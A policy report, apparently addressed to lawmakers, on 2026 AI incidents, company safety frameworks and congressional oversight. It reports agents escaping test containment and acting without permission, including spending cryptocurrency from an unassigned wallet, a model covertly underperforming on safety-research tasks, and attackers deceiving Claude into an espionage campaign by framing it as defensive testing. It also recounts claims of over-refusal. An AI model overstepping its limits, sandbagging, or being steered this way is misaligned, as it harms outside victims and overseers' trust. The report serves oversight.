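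All these rates combine the chance that a test has a dangerous fault with the chance that the model does harm when it meets one. Anthropic measured the second chance with its simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, which had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that the July rate was low mostly because the models seldom met a faulty test. A lawmaker who wants to know what happens when containment fails should ask how often the model does harm when a test is faulty.

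### How the first counts changed

Companies' first counts were too low, and OpenAI had to revise its own within a week. The table shows some later figures, which measure different things.

| Became public | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 4 | Anthropic's incidents, up from three in July | Muncaster |
| 16 September | 6 | Further OpenAI incidents | Fried and Sabin |
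| Early October | More than 100 | Organisations OpenAI had informed of unauthorised activity | Mint |
| Mid-October | 19 | Incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page | Forlini |
| 16 November | At least 80 | Incidents cited in California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Inc. Russia |

The third row comes from Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, which also says that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a late-September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may turn out to be trivial, so adding them to the other figures would be misleading.

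Outsiders found several of the cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents made nearly 30 edits. Later that month, researchers and government officials described at least four more incidents involving government and university websites, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). The known cases also include access to Australia's Medicare statistics service (Carlson, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, 2026).

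OpenAI's incident count grew through the autumn mainly because the company was searching old records, not because its models were behaving worse. Most of the 19 incidents on its page happened in May or June. In one of them, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI discovered this only in September.

The dates also matter for judging the remedies. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity. Incidents from June came before those measures, so they can't show whether the measures work. The October monitoring cases happened later, but they involved coding agents that staff were using, so they are weak evidence about the protections for training.

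### Companies that search look worse

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is biased towards companies that report their own failures. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has more entries mainly because it published more, so the counts should not be read as a safety ranking. METR warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not report or did not catch.

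Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's admission, which suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to search, and Anthropic encouraged other labs to do the same. Casar concluded more harshly that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Both readings are fair, but 22 House members then wrote to Anthropic, while a developer that had never checked its records had no known incidents for them to ask about. OpenAI made a similar complaint about California's lawsuit, which it said singled out one company for a problem that all large developers share. That complaint is self-serving, but it has some basis because prosecutors can sue only over incidents that someone has found.

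So far, bad publicity has not stopped either company from disclosing more. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research, completing about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist compared with 16% otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, credited the company for publishing results that looked terrible. The companies may believe in openness, or they may expect outsiders to find the incidents anyway. In either case, lawmakers can infer little about developers that have stayed silent.

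OpenAI now promises, under a voluntary procedure, to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, so the incidents most likely to have harmed outsiders may take longest to be published. While OpenAI was still writing the procedure, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough. The deadlines also don't cover incidents that OpenAI hasn't discovered.

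A lawmaker can reduce the unfairness by sending the same questions to every large developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. Each developer should say how many transcripts it has searched, over what period, by what method, and what it found. These details would show whether a company that reports no incidents has searched millions of transcripts, which would be reassuring, or has never looked.

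### A safe harbour for companies that report

Congress could create a safe harbour, a rule that spares a company some penalty if it finds and reports its own failure. American aviation has one for pilots, who can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report an unintentional violation within ten days. It does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

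The best argument for a safe harbour is that victims often depend on the company to tell them they were affected, as at least two of Anthropic's did in July. If every incident a company finds can lead to a lawsuit, its lawyers have a reason to recommend a narrow search. A mandatory reporting law would not remove that reason, because a company can report only what it knows about.

But a broad safe harbour could leave outsiders who were harmed by these incidents, and had no part in the tests, without compensation. It could also excuse bad decisions as well as accidents. OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and reporting the consequences later should not excuse that decision. It isn't clear that companies need the protection, since both have kept disclosing without it. A federal safe harbour would also have to override state law to stop a case like California's,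 even though states have so far been quicker than Congress to use binding orders against OpenAI.

It still seems worth trying a narrow version that spares a company regulatory penalties the first time a particular control fails, if the company promptly tells the victims and lets outsiders check how thoroughly it searched. Victims could still sue, and the company would lose the protection if it had hidden anything or if the same control failed again after the company had notice. OpenAI's new pilot programme for outside researchers would not yet meet the condition on outside checks. According to Inc. Russia, one participant, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, so it could not confirm that OpenAI's list of incidents is complete.

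## Questioning changes to a company's safety policy

In April 2026, Gottheimer asked Anthropic why it had rolled back some of its safety rules. In August, House members asked OpenAI whether it had followed its own safety rules. Lawmakers can investigate a rollback mainly by comparing the old and new texts, but to check whether a company followed its rules, they also need its internal records.

### How a safety framework works

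A framework is mostly a set of promises that take effect when tests show that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with an ordinary science degree make and use weapons such as biological ones. A model at that threshold needed ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3") protections against misuse by customers and theft of its weights by non-state attackers. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was comfortably below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

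OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that a High rating calls for tighter security, protection against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. At Critical, OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

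Management makes the decisions at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough and then tell the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to leadership, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

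Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Where version 2.2 was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the scaling officer and try to clarify the wording later, which gave the people the policy is supposed to restrain a large say in what it means.

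### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its safety policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It said it would "pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to delaying development in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither commitment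 applies if even one competitor has such a model and cannot make a strong case for its safety.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses training if the required security is missing | Anthropic delays only in the two situations above |
| Exception | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | The delay for a leading model ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
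| Protecting weights from theft by states | A requirement at the highest threshold for AI research ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Hacking ability | Under assessment, with no fixed threshold | Not a risk category |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Required before a model passes the next threshold | Mostly public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic's old pledge to pause AI development was weaker than its reputation suggested. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use temporary measures before it had to pause, and a footnote contained the exception for cases where competitors were careless. In their review *Anthropic’s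 RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle.

Version 3.0 still changes the default. Under version 2.2, the strong safeguards applied unless Anthropic invoked the footnote, in which case it had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

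Anthropic published version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 2 April, the day of Gottheimer's letter, and made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Anthropic attributed the edit to comments from readers. In version 3.4, from July, the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments don't require it, which states an intention but doesn't restore the pledge.

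### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety policy, it said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It also said that the federal government had been slow to act on AI safety, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

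Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One of Anthropic's board members described the old rule as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that the company really was worried, and a release without the promised safeguards would have caused a public controversy. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a report that calls the risk high and release the model anyway. They expect this to attract much less attention. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and needs an outside review of its risk reports only in narrow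 circumstances.

They were still fairly positive about the new version, because they would rather a company admit its limits than keep a promise it won't follow. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but in making it they concede that many people had taken more comfort from the old pledge than was justified.

If competition makes it impossible for a company to keep a promise to pause, that is an argument for a rule that binds its competitors too, whether or not Anthropic acted in good faith. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. A lawmaker could ask Anthropic which bill it would support to bring that about.

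### Did the policy change have anything to do with the leak?

The Claude Code leak came five weeks after version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect, so a reader of Gottheimer's letter could easily conclude that the company had relaxed its rules and then leaked its code.

The policy change did not cause the packaging error. The first Claude Code leak happened while an older, stricter version of the policy was in force. The policy's security rules focus mainly on model weights, and neither version has a rule about checking a software package for debugging files, so Anthropic could still have published the source map under version 2.2.

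However, the leak and the dropped pledge may both be signs that pressure to keep up with competitors is making Anthropic less cautious. Its chief commercial officer linked the leak to the company's fast release cycle, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the pledge. To show a common cause, a lawmaker would need evidence from inside the company, such as a proposal for an automated release check that managers postponed to meet a launch date.

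The leak is also a reason to ask who checks Anthropic's work. Under version 3.0, the public relies more on the company's own reports about its safeguards. A company that twice failed to notice its own source code in a public package may well describe its safeguards honestly and still be wrong about them. Gottheimer could have asked Anthropic to let outsiders verify the safeguards described in its first risk report. That request would have made sense whether or not the leak and the policy change had the same cause.

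### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it couldn't rule this out and chose to be cautious.

The rating also affected safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or works against them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered these safeguards.

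The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

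OpenAI was unsure whether the model had High cyber ability and whether it had long-range autonomy, but it treated these similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had the cyber ability and lacked the autonomy, and the second assumption spared the company a set of safeguards. OpenAI's reading of the ambiguous passage appeared in the system card, which it published on the day it released the model. A lawmaker could ask for any document from before February in which OpenAI read the passage the same way. Such a document would make OpenAI's defence much stronger.

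Casar and his colleagues returned to this dispute in question 22 of their August letter. They wrote that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards in place, and asked what it was doing to comply now that its models "clearly demonstrate" autonomy. They were right that the July attack had undermined the defence for newer models, since the agents had worked on their own for days. But the attack involved different models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

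The question is also too easy to answer, because OpenAI could list its current safeguards. The members could have asked when OpenAI first concluded that any of its models had long-range autonomy and which models it had used or released since then without the misalignment safeguards.

Question 11 is better. It asks who at OpenAI classified the models in the July incident, when and at what level, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. OpenAI's records should contain the answers. If OpenAI classified the prototype only after the attack, it did not use the framework to plan the test. OpenAI might also reply that the misalignment safeguards cover "large-scale internal deployment" and that a test is not a deployment. That reply would expose a gap in the framework, because the models got out during a test.

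OpenAI's reply evidently did not satisfy Casar, who asked about the classification again two days later. In July, the company had not directly answered Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models qualified on a plain reading of the framework. He acknowledged that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws in the July attack were serious enough.

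OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that preliminary evidence suggested its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had by then paused its largest planned training run of this kind and was preparing another version of the framework. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

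This was not necessarily a breach. The pledge, as Nolan quotes it, requires OpenAI to halt until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards for the Critical level. Read literally, that wording lets OpenAI resume as soon as it has written them down, whether or not the safeguards work. A lawmaker should ask for the written standards, the date OpenAI adopted them, and the evidence that it had met them before it resumed training. These questions should cite the April 2025 version of the framework, because a new version won't change what OpenAI was required to do in February or July.

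### How to compare two versions

A lawmaker first needs a dated copy of every version of the policy. Anthropic (2026) makes this easy by listing its policies with the date each one took effect. For several updates, it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. It provides none for version 3.0, which changed the policy the most. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, which never mentions pausing. Yet Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said its biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause.

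A lawmaker's staff should mark the differences between the old and new policies themselves. Software that compares documents is enough for a light edit, but it will flag nearly every line of a rewrite. In that case, it is more useful to list each promise in the old text and check whether Anthropic kept it, reworded it, turned it into a recommendation for the industry, or deleted it. Staff should look closely at verbs, because a company that says it "will" do something has promised more than one that says it "aspires" to.

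Definitions and footnotes need the same attention, since a company can weaken a promise by changing when it applies. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since version 3.0. In April it said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog. In July it explained that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic had a reason for this change, since the threshold is supposed to detect a sudden acceleration, but a reader who checked only the passage about pausing would have missed it.

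Once staff know what changed, the lawmaker should ask who approved each important change and what evidence they had. At Anthropic, this means asking for the papers that went to the board and the advice of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed the safety policy's threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since Anthropic has openly given ambiguity as a reason for the rewrite, but the board's papers would show whether the company expected its next model to cross the threshold.

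Lawmakers would learn the most by asking which releases the old policy, version 2.2, would have stopped. For each model released since 24 February, Anthropic could say whether that version would have required a safeguard the model lacked. The public record doesn't identify any such safeguard. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and a model that crossed the junior-researcher threshold would have needed those protections and a written safety case, which is different from having to pause.

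Mythos is the obvious model to ask about. Gottheimer feared that attackers would use it for hacking, but version 2.2 had no fixed threshold for hacking. Mythos's hacking ability alone, however dangerous, would not have triggered the old pledge. If Anthropic can show that the old text would have stopped nothing so far, the change has not yet made a practical difference, and a lawmaker should ask again when the next model comes out.

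This comparison can also reveal breaches. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The breach was trivial and the longer interval may have been sensible, but a lawmaker should notice when a company breaks a rule and then relaxes it. Anthropic also promises an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, and a lawmaker can ask to see the results.

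### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Lawmakers questioned AI companies about their safety promises before any state required companies to keep them. In July 2024 five senators, led by the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI whether it would honour a pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI had made the pledge a year earlier, when it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI, and had since disbanded the team. It replied that the pledge covered safety work across the company. The senators could object that this interpretation favoured OpenAI, but their letter gave them no way to check how much computing power went to safety work.

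A promise like this can have legal force under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and states have similar laws. The FTC has long used this power against companies that break their privacy policies. In 2004 it also acted against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher that loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected.

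Safety frameworks fit this law less well than privacy policies do. A customer who hands over data because of a privacy policy has an obvious complaint when the company breaks it. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training, though a bank or a government agency might care. A company that announces a new policy, as Anthropic did, is also in a much better position than one that keeps advertising a promise it has stopped following.

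California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more direct. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Johnston described this as a low floor, since a company can write whatever plan it likes and only has to follow it and be honest about it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not met even this standard with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

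The law may not cover a company's well-known safety policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and European rules and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). So a company could make an ambitious promise in its well-known policy and leave it out of the document a court would enforce. Before accusing a company of breaking the law, a lawmaker should check which document is its framework under SB 53 and whether the promise appears there. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to the voluntary policy, but that case would be harder to bring.

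A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to be vague. OpenAI's defence in February relied on a passage that the company itself called ambiguous, and a precise promise would have been easier to enforce against it. Lawmakers can counter this by asking a company to state, before its next release, which test results would require a safeguard and which would stop the launch.

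## Responding when outsiders exploit a model

Lawmakers know whose conduct to question when a company leaks its own code or loses control of a test, but this is less clear when an outsider breaks the company's rules to exploit its model. Lawmakers can treat the company as a victim, as a supplier that should have made its product harder to abuse, or as a source of intelligence about the attackers. The table shows how their questions differ across these three approaches.

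| Case | Company as victim | Company as supplier | Company as source of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use a model to attack others | Did they also get into the company's own systems? | Why did the company take so long to notice, and how long would it take now? | Who were they, and which agencies and companies received the evidence? |
| A competitor distils a model | Which abilities did it copy, and what did that cost the company? | How did it open so many accounts? | Who controls the accounts and the services that hid them? |
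| A user gets round a model's safeguards | Did the user take anything from the company? | Does the same approach still work on the current model? | Has anyone else tried it? |

All of these questions can be fair in a single case, but a member of Congress usually has five minutes with a witness, so it makes sense to start with who was harmed. A company bears most of the loss from distillation, so it has a good claim to be the victim. When spies use its model to break into other organisations, those organisations are the main victims, and the company should expect questions about its safeguards.

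Blaming a company for an attack can also conflict with seeking its help as a witness. Blame can discourage companies from reporting attacks, but a committee that treats the company only as a helpful witness may never find out why its safeguards failed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that relied on Claude. It published a report on 13 November attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and several attempts succeeded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) summarised the report in a letter to Amodei.

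The attackers ran Claude Code as an agent. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers hid what they were doing by telling Claude it was helping with defensive security tests and by dividing the work among many accounts so that each task looked harmless by itself.

Claude sometimes invented credentials or falsely claimed success, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers used known techniques, but their speed and scale worried Anthropic. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in models, gave a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude could do the work of a team of ten.

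Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared technical evidence with the authorities and other AI developers. It was highly confident that the group had Chinese state backing, partly because the targets matched China's known interests and the operators kept Chinese working hours and holidays. These patterns are suggestive, but a committee could reasonably ask the intelligence agencies in private whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusion.

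### What the committee asked Anthropic

The letter to Amodei, dated 26 November, came from three Republican chairmen: Andrew Garbarino of the full committee, and Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen of two subcommittees. They asked him to testify on 17 December. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), this would be the first time an Anthropic executive appeared before Congress about the campaign. The chairmen credited the company with a central role in detecting and disrupting the campaign. They did not ask for documents or include a list of questions.

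Graham testified instead of Amodei, alongside witnesses from Google, a quantum security company and an investment firm. The chairmen had asked for Amodei himself, but the House Homeland Security Committee wrote in *Subcommittee Chairmen Ogles, Brecheen Announce Hearing With Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange* (2025) that they had requested "representatives of each company".

The House Homeland Security Committee's official hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that members took very different approaches. Ogles thanked Anthropic for its report and called the campaign an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, also called it an attack on the country. Graham's written statement, however, listed the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well have been American, but lawmakers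 should find out how many before calling the campaign an attack on the United States.

Of the members, Magaziner most clearly treated Anthropic as a supplier. He asked why it had taken about two weeks to detect the campaign and how it would detect a similar one faster. Graham replied that the attackers had hidden their location, split up the work and deceived the model. This explained the delay, but Graham didn't say how much faster Anthropic would detect the next campaign. Graham's written statement described better detection tools but not how well they worked. Magaziner could have asked how early in this campaign those tools would have raised an alert.

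He also suggested that a request to find weaknesses in a computer system should be flagged immediately. But defenders make the same request all the time. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused too much of the work. A flag that prompts someone to review an account would do less damage than an automatic refusal, but a lawmaker should ask how many legitimate users would be flagged.

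Magaziner spent much of his five minutes criticising the sale of advanced chips to China, then asked the witnesses what regulation would guarantee a baseline of safeguards. Royal Hansen of Google described his company's own security framework and an industry coalition, neither of which is regulation, and Magaziner had no time left to follow up.

Several other members treated Anthropic as a source of intelligence. Brecheen asked how the government could improve the sharing of information about attacks, and Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, asked whether that sharing was happening fast enough. Graham said that sharing should always be faster and that companies needed quick, secure channels to the government and to each other. But when Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what federal cybersecurity officials could see when someone misused an AI tool, Graham did not know. He also could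 not name the part of the Department of Homeland Security that Anthropic worked with. Members would do better to send factual questions like these to the company and the department before the hearing.

A company that gives lawmakers intelligence may also have policies to promote. Graham recommended more government testing of models, more information sharing and tight limits on China's access to advanced chips. The chip limits may be wise, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. After the hearing, Graham received one written question, about the future of AI safety in an age of quantum computing, and Anthropic used its answer to repeat these recommendations. A question about the two-week delay would have been more useful.

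### What followed the hearing

The committee majority's summary of the hearing, House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025), quoted questions from three Republicans but not Magaziner's. Such omissions are normal in a party press release, but this one left the most direct challenge to Anthropic out of the version many people would read. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported that Ogles had raised the possibility of a working group on the subject. At the hearing, he suggested that it include members of both parties and report back to Congress.

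Much of the later contact was private. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, met committee members from both parties, and they mostly discussed distillation and export controls. In the spring of 2026, Graham helped brief House members about Mythos. According to an attendee quoted by CyberScoop, the members focused on keeping America's lead in computing power and asked whether the government was using the model.

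Ogles's subcommittee held another public hearing on 4 June, about advanced models and AI coding tools. One witness was Sandra Joyce, a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). The committee wanted information about attackers, and her job is to learn about them.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a competitor sends it many prompts through its public interface and saves the answers. The competitor then trains its own model on them, adjusting the weights to make each saved answer a more likely response to its prompt. If the prompts are mostly about programming, the new model should improve mainly at programming. The competitor never obtains the original weights, so its model only imitates the original and may be much weaker on tasks the prompts did not cover.

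Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but they object when other companies distil these models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI made its allegations in a memo to a House committee, and Anthropic in a blog post.

In a letter of 29 April, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) summarised the allegations that the three companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with American models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly hid their location to get round regional restrictions and replaced banned accounts within hours. One allegedly redirected half of its traffic to a new American model within a day of its release.

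If the accounts shared the work evenly, each had about 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a programmer who uses the tool daily. An AI company that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss the coordination. The 2025 espionage campaign also used many accounts, so lawmakers could ask whether the company now looks for accounts that are working together. They would then be treating the company as a supplier, although it is also the victim.

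The committees called distillation theft and argued that the harm goes beyond lost profits, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once a developer releases them. The White House reached a similar conclusion in a memo of 23 April. These concerns are reasonable, but the committees took their figures from the American companies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. Lawmakers should ask to see the evidence that links the accounts to each Chinese company, in confidence if necessary.

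### The letter to Cursor's maker

Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, addressed the letter of 29 April to Anysphere, an American company that makes the programming tool Cursor. They were investigating what happens when American products are built on Chinese models.

On 19 March Anysphere released the model Composer 2. The company said it had further trained an existing model, but did not say which one. Within hours an outside developer found an identifier showing that this was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere confirmed this, and one of its founders admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

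The chairmen treated Anysphere as a supplier with duties to its customers. Cursor had more than a million daily users and could read their source code, which might include trade secrets or security systems. The chairmen made six requests for documents and information, due on 13 May, asked for a briefing by 20 May, and told the company to preserve its records.

The best request is for records of Anysphere's discussions about whether and when to reveal where the model came from. Those records could show whether the omission was an oversight, as the founder suggested, or deliberate. Another good request is for every security test of a Chinese model used in Cursor or, if there were none, the reasons. A company can't satisfy that request with a general statement about taking security seriously.

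The first request is much too broad for a two-week deadline. It covers all documents about any direct or indirect relationship with any Chinese entity, including investors and affiliates of several large companies. The chairmen would probably have learned more, and sooner, if they had first asked for a list of relationships and then chosen which to examine.

The letter also combines several risks that need different evidence. It shows convincingly that Anysphere used a Moonshot model. It reports allegations that Moonshot distilled American models, but gives no evidence that the copied answers were used to train Kimi K2.5. Using the model does not necessarily send customers' code to China, because anyone with the weights can run it on American servers. The chairmen sensibly asked for a full account of where the data goes.

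A Chinese model could still be risky on an American server if it produced unsafe code. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a security investor, cited research by the company CrowdStrike that found a DeepSeek model wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. He said this might be an unintended result of the training data. Whatever the cause, the finding is a good reason to test these models before using them, whether or not their makers copied anyone.

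### Did the Claude Code leak help anyone distil Claude?

Gottheimer raised distillation and the Claude Code leak in the same letter, but the public evidence does not connect them. OpenAI and Anthropic alleged distillation campaigns in February, more than a month before the leak on 31 March, so the leak cannot have caused those campaigns. Garbarino and Moolenaar wrote four weeks after the leak and did not mention it.

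Distillation also doesn't require the leaked code, although the code might help a little. For example, it could show how Claude Code phrases its instructions to the model or what its requests to Anthropic's servers look like. Someone copying the model could then try to make their own traffic look like that of ordinary customers.

This is possible but not established. A lawmaker could test it by asking Anthropic whether suspected distillation increased after 31 March, and whether any of the suspicious traffic imitated details that only the leaked code revealed. Unless the answer is yes, lawmakers should treat the leak as a release-process failure and distillation as a separate problem.

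### GAO's tests of four chatbots

For the chatbot audit that Senator Hassan requested, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as customers would, without telling the companies. The report is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November.

The investigators chose the four products using surveys and web traffic, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They randomly assigned two products to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to a scenario in which an attack on the electrical grid caused economic harm. At first, all four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards, and each product provided usable information in less than 12 hours.

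According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found them feasible. CBS News reported that one product put roads in the wrong place and another missed high walls that would have blocked the view of a target. GAO did not publish its prompts or reveal which product produced which plan.

GAO acknowledged that the details were "not novel" and that many were already online. It was concerned that the chatbots had put them together in hours, when the work could otherwise have taken weeks or months. That time saving is plausible, but the four tests did not measure it, because no comparison group did the same work with an ordinary search engine. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

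Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester who lied about a request's purpose could obtain harmful content, but it said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also argued that there were too few trials to compare the products or draw statistical conclusions, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT and said the chatbot had refused many requests or given safer answers. GAO replied that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that someone could use in an attack. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said they were continuing to improve their models.

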